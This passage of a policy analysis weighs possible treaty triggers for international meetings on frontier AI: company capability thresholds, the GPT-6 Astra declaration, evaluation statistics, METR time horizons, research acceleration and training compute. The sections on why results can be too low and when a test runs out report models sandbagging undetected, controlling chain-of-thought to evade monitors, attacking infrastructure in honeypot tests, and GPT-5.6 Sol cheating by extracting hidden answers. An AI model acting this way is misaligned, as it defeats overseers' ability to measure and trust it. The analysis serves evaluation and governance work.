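The simplest trigger to write would oblige the parties to meet whenever a developer declares that a model has reached the top level in its own framework. The companies have already written these definitions, and a declaration has a clear date. But the companies define their top levels differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* presents its capability thresholds as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, but it used the cyber wording paraphrased below when it declared Astra's level on 1 September.

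| Company and level | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help; or plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from a broad goal alone | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen of the most serious class; or, with the right equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
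| Google DeepMind, "Critical Capability Level" | Can help with a cyberattack enough to heighten the risk of severe harm, if there are no safeguards | The same test, applied to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Anthropic, highest relevant threshold | No separate threshold in version 3.1 | Significant help with novel weapons capable of catastrophic damage |

OpenAI describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind starts from the harm that could follow. Google DeepMind's cyber category also covers models that help a human attacker, so a model doesn't have to act alone to reach the level.

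Suppose Halden's model helps criminals attack companies much faster, but uses only known flaws and needs a person to direct it. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it could reach the critical level if the extra attacks could do severe harm. Under OpenAI's, it would probably be "High", the level below "Critical", because "High" covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic could still restrict the model's release. Whether the parties had to meet would therefore depend on which company had built the model. A developer that wanted to avoid attention would also have a reason to define its top level more narrowly.

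Companies also use different baselines. To reach OpenAI's High level for biology, a model must give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. By that reasoning, one more dangerous model adds little risk if several are already available, but the parties may then have more reason to meet. A trigger should therefore depend on the capability, not on the company's later decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

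Any trigger that refers to company frameworks would change whenever the companies revised them. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024, the latest without a press release, according to the newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, weeks after a major rewrite, because readers had found the wording of its AI research threshold unclear. After two years of using earlier versions, the company was less sure when a model crosses a threshold, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*. The parties could copy a fixed version of each definition into an annex, but it would soon be out of date. It seems better for them to write one set of thresholds and let a technical body update it.

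InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had proposed common capability limits and wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure whether a model can attack a hospital. A shared list of tasks would suit a treaty better, though it would need more upkeep.

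### GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026

Astra is an example of how these steps work when a company expects to cross its own top threshold. Over a few days in early August, OpenAI's internal tests showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

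OpenAI made the declaration on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

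The definition requires unknown flaws of every severity in *many* critical systems, but the published examples come from only a few, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same elsewhere. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on 226 challenges that used real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any challenge in the hardest group. Astra would therefore have missed a treaty threshold of one solved challenge in that group, even though OpenAI had declared the model Critical.

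OpenAI's decision to declare the level anyway was cautious, and a treaty should not discourage that kind of caution. But the company also controlled when it made the declaration. Its framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. It declared the level four days later, and in the same announcement judged the safeguards sufficient for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. Without one, another government would have little to check OpenAI's judgement against.

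The deadlines from the Halden example (three days, then ten, then 30) show what a treaty would have required.

| Event that starts the process | Date in 2026 | Notification due | Determination due | Session opens by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | 7 August | 10 August | 20 August | 19 September |
| OpenAI declares the Critical level | 1 September | 4 September | 14 September | 14 October |
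| Release begins | 3 September | 6 September | 16 September | 16 October |

The earliest the session could have opened was 16 days after the release began. Skipping the panel would still have been too slow, because 30 days from OpenAI's announcement is 6 September, which was also after the release began. To meet before the release, the parties would have needed to open the session within 26 days of the announcement.

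The lighter steps would have been more useful, because an alert on 10 August and a consultation two days later would have given experts three weeks to ask what Astra could do, which safeguards OpenAI planned and which of their own systems needed urgent repairs. If the trigger had been the formal declaration, the notification would not have been due until the day after the release began.

An earlier trigger requires a lower standard of proof, and the panel would have to apply that standard. OpenAI had full access to Astra and still took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a declaration. Five outside testers could hardly do the same work in ten days. They could probably confirm that the August results were genuine and did not rule out the Critical level, which may be enough to justify a meeting.

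The treaty would also have to make compulsory the kind of notice that OpenAI volunteered on 7 August, when it disclosed preliminary findings about an unreleased model. OpenAI's framework promises to publish results for major deployments, which does not clearly cover such findings. OpenAI published a fuller account of the tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, and another developer might have waited until then to disclose its results.

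### How much ten runs can show

A numerical threshold might prevent arguments about words such as "many". The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has the kind of test a treaty might use, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in six of ten.

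If a treaty obliged its parties to meet when a model succeeded in at least half of runs, the May result would have met the threshold and the April result would not have. But ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds.

Let *p* be the model's true success rate and *X* the number of successes in ten independent runs. The chance of exactly *k* successes is

P(*X* = *k*) = C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

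where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of ten. A 95% interval contains the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes, the lower limit is the value of *p* at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the value at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 7% to 65%. For six successes, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

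Both intervals include 50%, so neither result shows whether the model's true success rate was above or below the threshold. The results also don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had the same success rate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). A model with a true success rate of 30% would still meet the threshold in about 15% of ten-run tests, and one with a rate of 60% would miss it in about 17%.

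The treaty could instead specify how confident the testers must be. If they had to be confident that the true rate was above half, using the same intervals, they would need at least nine successes in ten, and neither result would have led to a meeting. If the parties had to meet unless the testers were confident that the rate was *below* half, two successes would be enough, and the parties would have met in April. The choice between these rules affects whether the parties meet more than the difference between the two models does.

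More runs would narrow the interval. Thirty successes in 100 runs would give an interval of about 21% to 40%, safely below half. Sixty in 100 would give about 50% to 70%, which is still borderline. But extra runs take time and computing power, and because they all use one simulated network, they would not show how the model performs on a different network or against defenders who respond to the attack.

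Half is also probably the wrong threshold. An attacker with a 30% chance of success has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, if nobody notices the failures. Because a false alarm would do little harm, a single completed run is probably a better threshold for a duty to meet. With that threshold, the trigger would have applied in April. It could still miss a weaker model, since one that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, but it would not depend on whether a model happened to complete four runs or five.

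### A biology trial that settled little

For biological weapons, even deciding what to measure is difficult. The most direct evidence would come from testing whether people with AI help do better in a real laboratory than people without it. A randomised trial published in February 2026 did this with 153 novices and mid-2025 models, using harmless laboratory work as a stand-in for weapons work.

Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, which was the main endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those without it. With about 76 people in each group, these figures represent four and five people, so one more success in the AI group would have removed the difference.

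A further analysis pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied success by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If a treaty set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success, the trial could not show whether the models had met it.

The trial gives some reason to doubt that a model's high score on written biology questions translates directly into laboratory skill, and it makes a very large effect on novices less likely for those models. But so few people completed the tasks that a real effect could easily go unnoticed. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 640 people, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

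A larger trial would also take longer, and the models in this one were already more than half a year old when the results appeared. Astra came out about a year after those models did. If treaty parties waited for this kind of proof, they would always be judging an earlier generation of models.

The trial also doesn't closely match the companies' thresholds. OpenAI's High level uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while participants working without AI in 2025 could use anything online by then. OpenAI's Critical level concerns helping experts or working without human intervention, and a trial of novices provides almost no evidence on either. For biology, a treaty will probably have to base alerts on quicker tests of knowledge and planning, and use laboratory trials to check how informative those tests are.

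### Why a result can be too low

OpenAI treats any single evaluation of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. The same model may later perform better with a better scaffold, more computing power or better instructions. Google DeepMind warns that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a capability than the company puts into assessing it. An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, and a company that wants a low score can get one by testing less thoroughly, without falsifying anything.

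Safeguards can hide a capability too. In OpenAI's tests with adversarial prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel that tested the ordinary commercial version might find Astra less capable than its predecessor because it refused more often. OpenAI produced its published capability results with the special access it gives to cyber defenders. A treaty panel would need at least that access, and preferably a version without refusals, since someone who stole the model could try to remove the safeguards.

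The hardest problem is a model that detects it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness" and deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". A model can show evaluation awareness without sandbagging.

OpenAI's tests of Astra provide some of the strongest recent evidence that sandbagging could work. When researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations undetected. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and puts less incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because failing on purpose may need much less reasoning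 than succeeding.

More than one company has this problem. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found that Google's safety report showed much higher evaluation awareness in Argon than before, with conflicting evidence on how much it affected the results. He also noted that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a reason to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks. The assessment of biological and other weapons in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a separate section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

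This evidence shows that a low score from such a model deserves less trust than it once did, because a method that testers use to detect sandbagging is becoming less reliable. It does not show that a model has hidden a dangerous capability on its own initiative. OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra did well enough in the cyber tests for the company to declare its highest level.

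Evaluation awareness causes more trouble for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness. A treaty should not let a good result on a test of behaviour cancel a worrying result on a test of capability.

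The usual remedy for these problems is to have independent teams repeat the tests. This works well against chance, weak elicitation and a developer's wish for a low score, because each team brings its own methods and has less interest in the outcome. It works less well against evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises one artificial network may recognise them all. Testers can reduce that risk by changing the tasks often and making them more like ordinary work. Another remedy, suggested in OpenAI's framework, is to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do without sandbagging. For a trigger, that would mean lowering the threshold for models that have shown they can hide their abilities.

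Repeated testing can also begin before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. If a treaty gave the panel access at each stage, the panel would have several chances to catch a capability that an earlier test had missed, and the first would come well before release.

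The panel would still need a rule for conflicting results. It should generally accept the higher result rather than average them, because a failed attempt may reflect the tester's limitations, while a documented success shows that the model can do the task. If Halden's staff count seven networks and a less experienced team counts two, the panel should use seven, unless the model had seen the solutions in training or Halden's staff had helped it. Either problem can inflate a result, and OpenAI was right to build new tasks when it suspected that a model had seen the solutions. The panel can check for both problems by reading the logs and running new tasks, but it has no comparable way to confirm that a model that failed had performed at its full ability.

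## Triggers based on jumps in capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation compares a model with a fixed level of capability. A treaty could also compare each new model with earlier ones, and oblige the parties to meet when capability has grown much faster than the recent trend. Rival governments would then need to agree on how fast capability normally grows, rather than on how much of it is dangerous.

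Several measures of AI capability have grown roughly exponentially, so it is easiest to count in doublings. If a measure usually doubles every *d* days, it should double *t*/*d* times in *t* days. The number of doublings between an old value and a new one is log₂(new/old). The jump, *J*, is the difference between the two:

*J* = log₂(new / old) − *t* / *d*

Suppose a measure usually doubles every 120 days. Over 60 days, it should grow by half a doubling. If it quadruples instead, it has grown by two doublings, and the jump is the difference, 1.5 doublings. A jump of zero means that progress is on trend, and a jump of one doubling means that a model arrived 120 days early.

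### How METR estimates a time horizon

The formula suits METR's time horizon well, because METR reports it as a length of time that has grown exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages their successful times. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

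P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*L* / *h*)^β)

Here *L* is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, and METR's notes on the measure's limits (2026) point out that it is not the length of time a model can work on its own.

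The value of *d* is uncertain because it depends on the tasks and years used to estimate it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks were different. The estimate was 89 days when calculated from 2024 onward and 196 days from 2019 onward. The parties would have to write either one value or a rule for calculating it into the treaty. Governments that wanted fewer meetings would argue for a short doubling time, because it raises the amount of progress that counts as normal.

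### Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes in its January update, and Opus 4.6's at 719 minutes in its analysis of its modelling choices (2026). The gain is log₂(719/320), or 1.17 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, the trend predicts 0.56 doublings over those 73 days, so the jump above trend is 0.61 doublings. With a doubling time of 89 days, the trend predicts 0.82, so the jump is 0.35. On these figures, Opus 4.6 was between one and three months ahead of the trend.

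That is weak evidence of a jump. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so the newer model's figure falls within the older one's margin of error. METR also corrected its method on 3 March, between the two estimates, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The next table compares the same two models using figures from before and after the correction. Some of the figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's reading of METR's data file in October 2026. The last row uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time.

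| Figures used | Opus 4.5, minutes | Opus 4.6, minutes | Doublings gained | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, neither corrected | 320 | about 870 | 1.44 | +0.89 |
| 50% horizon, only Opus 4.6 corrected | 320 | 719 | 1.17 | +0.61 |
| 50% horizon, both corrected | about 294 | about 720 | 1.29 | +0.73 |
| 80% horizon, both corrected | about 49 | about 70 | 0.51 | −0.05 |

The top two rows use a doubling time of 131 days, and the bottom two use METR's current estimate of 129 days. The 50% horizon shows a jump but the 80% horizon does not, although both come from the same runs.

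A few tasks can also determine whether a model's improvement counts as a jump. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from almost twelve hours to a little over seven. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. But if Opus 4.5's horizon stayed near 294 minutes (4.9 hours) without the public tasks, the increase would no longer count as a jump.

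The curve can also produce a lower score from a strictly better record, which a treaty body would find hard to explain to a suspicious delegation. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the result fell from twelve hours to nine, because the curve could drop more steeply.

Metavert gives current intervals of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. If the two errors are independent, the jump could be anywhere from about 1.3 doublings below trend to 2.7 above it. With that much noise, the jump between two models exactly on trend would appear to be at least a full doubling above trend about one time in six. Assuming independence overstates the noise somewhat, because both models attempted the same tasks and some errors will cancel out. Even so, one alarming comparison shouldn't be enough to require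 ministers to meet.

The results also take time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it published its figures 25 days after the release of Opus 4.5 and 15 days after the release of Opus 4.6. It skips some models for lack of capacity. In early October 2026, Metavert found that METR had last updated its list on 8 May, so the list had no figure for GPT-6 Astra. If the parties wanted to use time horizons, they would need to pay for a testing body that measures every leading model, preferably before release.

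### Why the choice of indicator matters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have taken different exams. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models that were tested on both.

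The index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year rather than a constant percentage, so the formula becomes the points gained minus the points expected. From April to September 2026 the index rose about 5 points. At Epoch's trend of about 14 points a year, it would have risen just under 6 in those five months, so there was no upward jump.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 were very different that same summer. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, the best score more than doubled in six weeks, from 30.16% on 24 July (Claude Opus 5) to 62.7% on 3 September (Astra). Astra also scored 99.9% that day with a different harness (scaffold), which used features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in memory.

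Some of this contrast comes from the way benchmarks work. Scores on a single test tend to stay near zero while models are too weak for most of it, then rise quickly and level off near 100%. Steady improvement in a model can therefore produce a sudden rise in its score. The best ARC-AGI-3 score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September the test was still less than six months old, so nobody had a reliable trend to compare the new result with.

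The Epoch index smooths out these surges, but it could also hide a large advance in one dangerous skill, such as cyberattacks, if the model's general score stayed on trend. Astra may be an example, since OpenAI declared it Critical for cyberattacks when the index showed nothing unusual. A treaty would probably need a separate measure for each danger, plus the broad index to check whether overall progress was speeding up.

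The right harness also depends on the purpose of the test. Testers should give the old and new models the same harness to find out whether the new one is better, but should give the new model the best harness available to find out what an attacker could do with it. ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so it is the right one for measuring a jump, while the 99.9% would be more informative for a fixed-level trigger. If the treaty referred only to "the model's score", the parties would have to argue after the event about which number counts.

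Even broad measures of capability can give conflicting results, as two did for Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index put the model about 5.8 points above the previous trend, equivalent to roughly five months of progress. METR's time horizon for an early version of the model was about 17.4 hours, against 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. That is half a doubling, almost exactly in line with the time-horizon trend. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.7 scored within about a point of the index's old trend.

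There is also more than one reasonable way to draw a trend. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The best description was two separate trends, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off improvement and then progressed two to three times as fast as older models. Early reasoning models would therefore look like an extraordinary jump if a single trend were drawn through both groups, while the rapid progress that followed would look normal if the trend covered only reasoning models.

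### When a test runs out

The figure of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview is less certain than the earlier ones, with a margin of error from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR's progress report for February 2026 had already called the enlarged set of tasks "nearly saturated". Once a model can do almost every task in a test, a much better model gets almost the same score, so the test can no longer detect a jump in capability.

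METR can add longer tasks, but they are expensive to build and to time. One 100-hour task would occupy an expert for two and a half working weeks, and METR would want several experts to attempt it. METR already has the weakest evidence for how long its longest tasks take, since it had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The rest use estimates, and METR found that one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four.

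OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different kind of failure by cheating. METR's evaluation (June 2026) found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon therefore depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts. The table adds the jump to Sol from Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. METR published its evaluation of Sol 141 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so the trend predicts 1.09 doublings.

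| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Jump from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | −1.2 |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | +1.5 |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given | over +3.4 |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would put the model more than a doubling *below* trend. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond others based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but a treaty panel couldn't rely on the trend, because a test for departures from it can't assume that it has continued.

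The parties should therefore agree in advance how to score cheating. Counting it as failure seems right for the main estimate, since the aim is to measure how well a model does the work. They could also treat an unusable result as grounds for an alert. If the official testers can't say within a factor of 20 how capable a new model is, other governments would want to know. METR's finding that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour would be worth sharing in any case.

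### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI systems speed up AI research, other measures of capability will rise faster, and governments will have less time to respond to each new result. The pace of research could therefore be a separate indicator.

Anthropic has a test of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In September 2026 it found that this had not happened. Its estimate at the time was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

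A sustained acceleration changes the slope of the trend, whereas after a jump, such as one exceptional model arriving early, progress continues at its old rate. If the pace of progress doubled, capability would move further ahead of the old trend every month, but starting from a doubling time of 129 days, it would take another 129 days to get one doubling ahead. A direct measure of the pace of research could warn the parties sooner than the jump formula, if they could trust it.

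Most of the evidence for jumps in capability comes from the developers. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings behind the index. A threshold of 25% would have required a meeting, but a slightly different interpretation of "leads" might have put the share at 15% or 40%, and other governments had no way to check the figure.

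Other company figures are also hard to translate into faster progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from standard economic models that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

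Staff surveys are weaker still. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Other parts of research may be holding progress back, or people may be bad at estimating their own productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised an earlier survey because Anthropic hadn't disclosed the questions or how long people spent answering. METR's review of Anthropic's February report (2026) objected to the small sample, among other things, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk.

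Some of the alternatives in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would be easier to audit. They include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions. A government could check this spending in a company's accounts. But capital's share might rise simply because computing equipment became more expensive, so this measure would be better as supporting evidence than as a trigger.

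The most informative figures so far come from METR, an outside research group that studied Anthropic from mid-August to late October, using internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

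This result is so close to two that the wording of a trigger would decide whether the parties met. If testers had to show that the pace had at least doubled, 1.9 would not be enough. If the parties had to meet unless testers could rule out a doubling, they would meet, because two lies well inside the interval. The second wording is better for a duty to meet, because by the time the whole interval lay above two, progress might have been running at twice its old pace for a year or more. As with incidents, the parties can wait until they meet to consider what caused the acceleration.

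A trigger that counted only public releases would have missed part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was an isolated step and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed, but that argument fails once unreleased models are included.

The same episode shows the problem with letting developers measure themselves. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which the company was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private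 report. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers of the public version would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic concluded in September that it had not crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read later evidence as showing that it had.

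Other governments could not have settled the disagreement from the published material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised another report on where the company stood against its policy.

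McCandlish's second reason is serious because a treaty that circulated methods for faster research would add to the problem it was meant to address. A panel could examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its determination and a statement of how much it could not see. METR's arrangement came close to this, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But METR had access by invitation, and its study took nearly twice as long as the 43-day process in the Halden example. A treaty panel would need continuous access to update an existing estimate instead of starting from nothing.

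### A jump or a fixed level

Even if jumps could be measured perfectly, a trigger based on them would have a large weakness, because steady progress would never set it off. With a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year and fiftyfold in two. In two years, the horizon would go from tasks that take 12 hours to tasks that take about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, without any model arriving ahead of trend. The parties might never have to meet during that time.

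Recalculating *d* after each new model can make this worse, because an acceleration gradually becomes part of the trend and the measured jump shrinks. Comparing each model only with its predecessor has a similar effect. A developer could release four models, each 0.4 doublings above the trend projected from the one before, and never reach a threshold of one doubling, even though the last model was 1.6 doublings above the original trend. To avoid both problems, the parties should fix the starting value and the doubling time in advance, and change them only when they meet.

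With a fixed-level trigger, the parties meet when a model first reaches a stated capability, however gradually it gets there. For time horizons, they might choose 40 hours and 160 hours, roughly a working week and a working month. If time horizons kept growing on trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a model would reach the first level after about seven months and the second about eight and a half months later. Faster progress would bring the meetings forward, and the parties would not have to agree on what the trend was.

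Fixed levels also have weaknesses. The parties have to choose them before anyone knows which level matters, and a new kind of model could be dangerous well below the number in the treaty. The tests also need enough range, and METR's 2026 set of tasks couldn't have reliably shown whether a model had reached 40 hours. Fixed levels are only a little less vulnerable to noise than jumps, because most of the uncertainty in the Opus comparison comes from the newer model, which a fixed-level trigger would also have to measure.

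A jump trigger is still useful for catching surprises, including a sudden gain that leaves a model below every fixed level. But it can't reliably distinguish a real gain from a measurement error on the day the result comes in. It would be better for a jump to trigger an alert and a consultation, in which experts could rerun the test and look for the same jump on other measures. If a new leading model appeared every two months and noise produced a false alarm one time in six, there would be about one unnecessary consultation a year. An extraordinary session should require either that a model reach a fixed level or that a separate measure confirm the jump.

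## Triggers based on large training runs

A trigger based on training compute can apply before there is a model to test, because a developer must arrange chips and electricity in advance and can use those plans to estimate how many operations the run will take. The estimate is fairly reliable, but it is a much less reliable guide to how dangerous the model will be.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to count training compute in its guidelines for developers. One starts from the design of the model:

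*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's learned numbers) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, which gives the factor of six. If Halden plans to train a 200-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, the run will take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

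The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. With 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This agrees with the estimate in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

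The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *U* × *L*

*N* is the number of chips, *H* the peak speed of each, *U* the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and *L* the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer has 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed. Together the chips perform 3.96 × 10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29, and Halden's run would take them a week.

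Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that passed 10^25.

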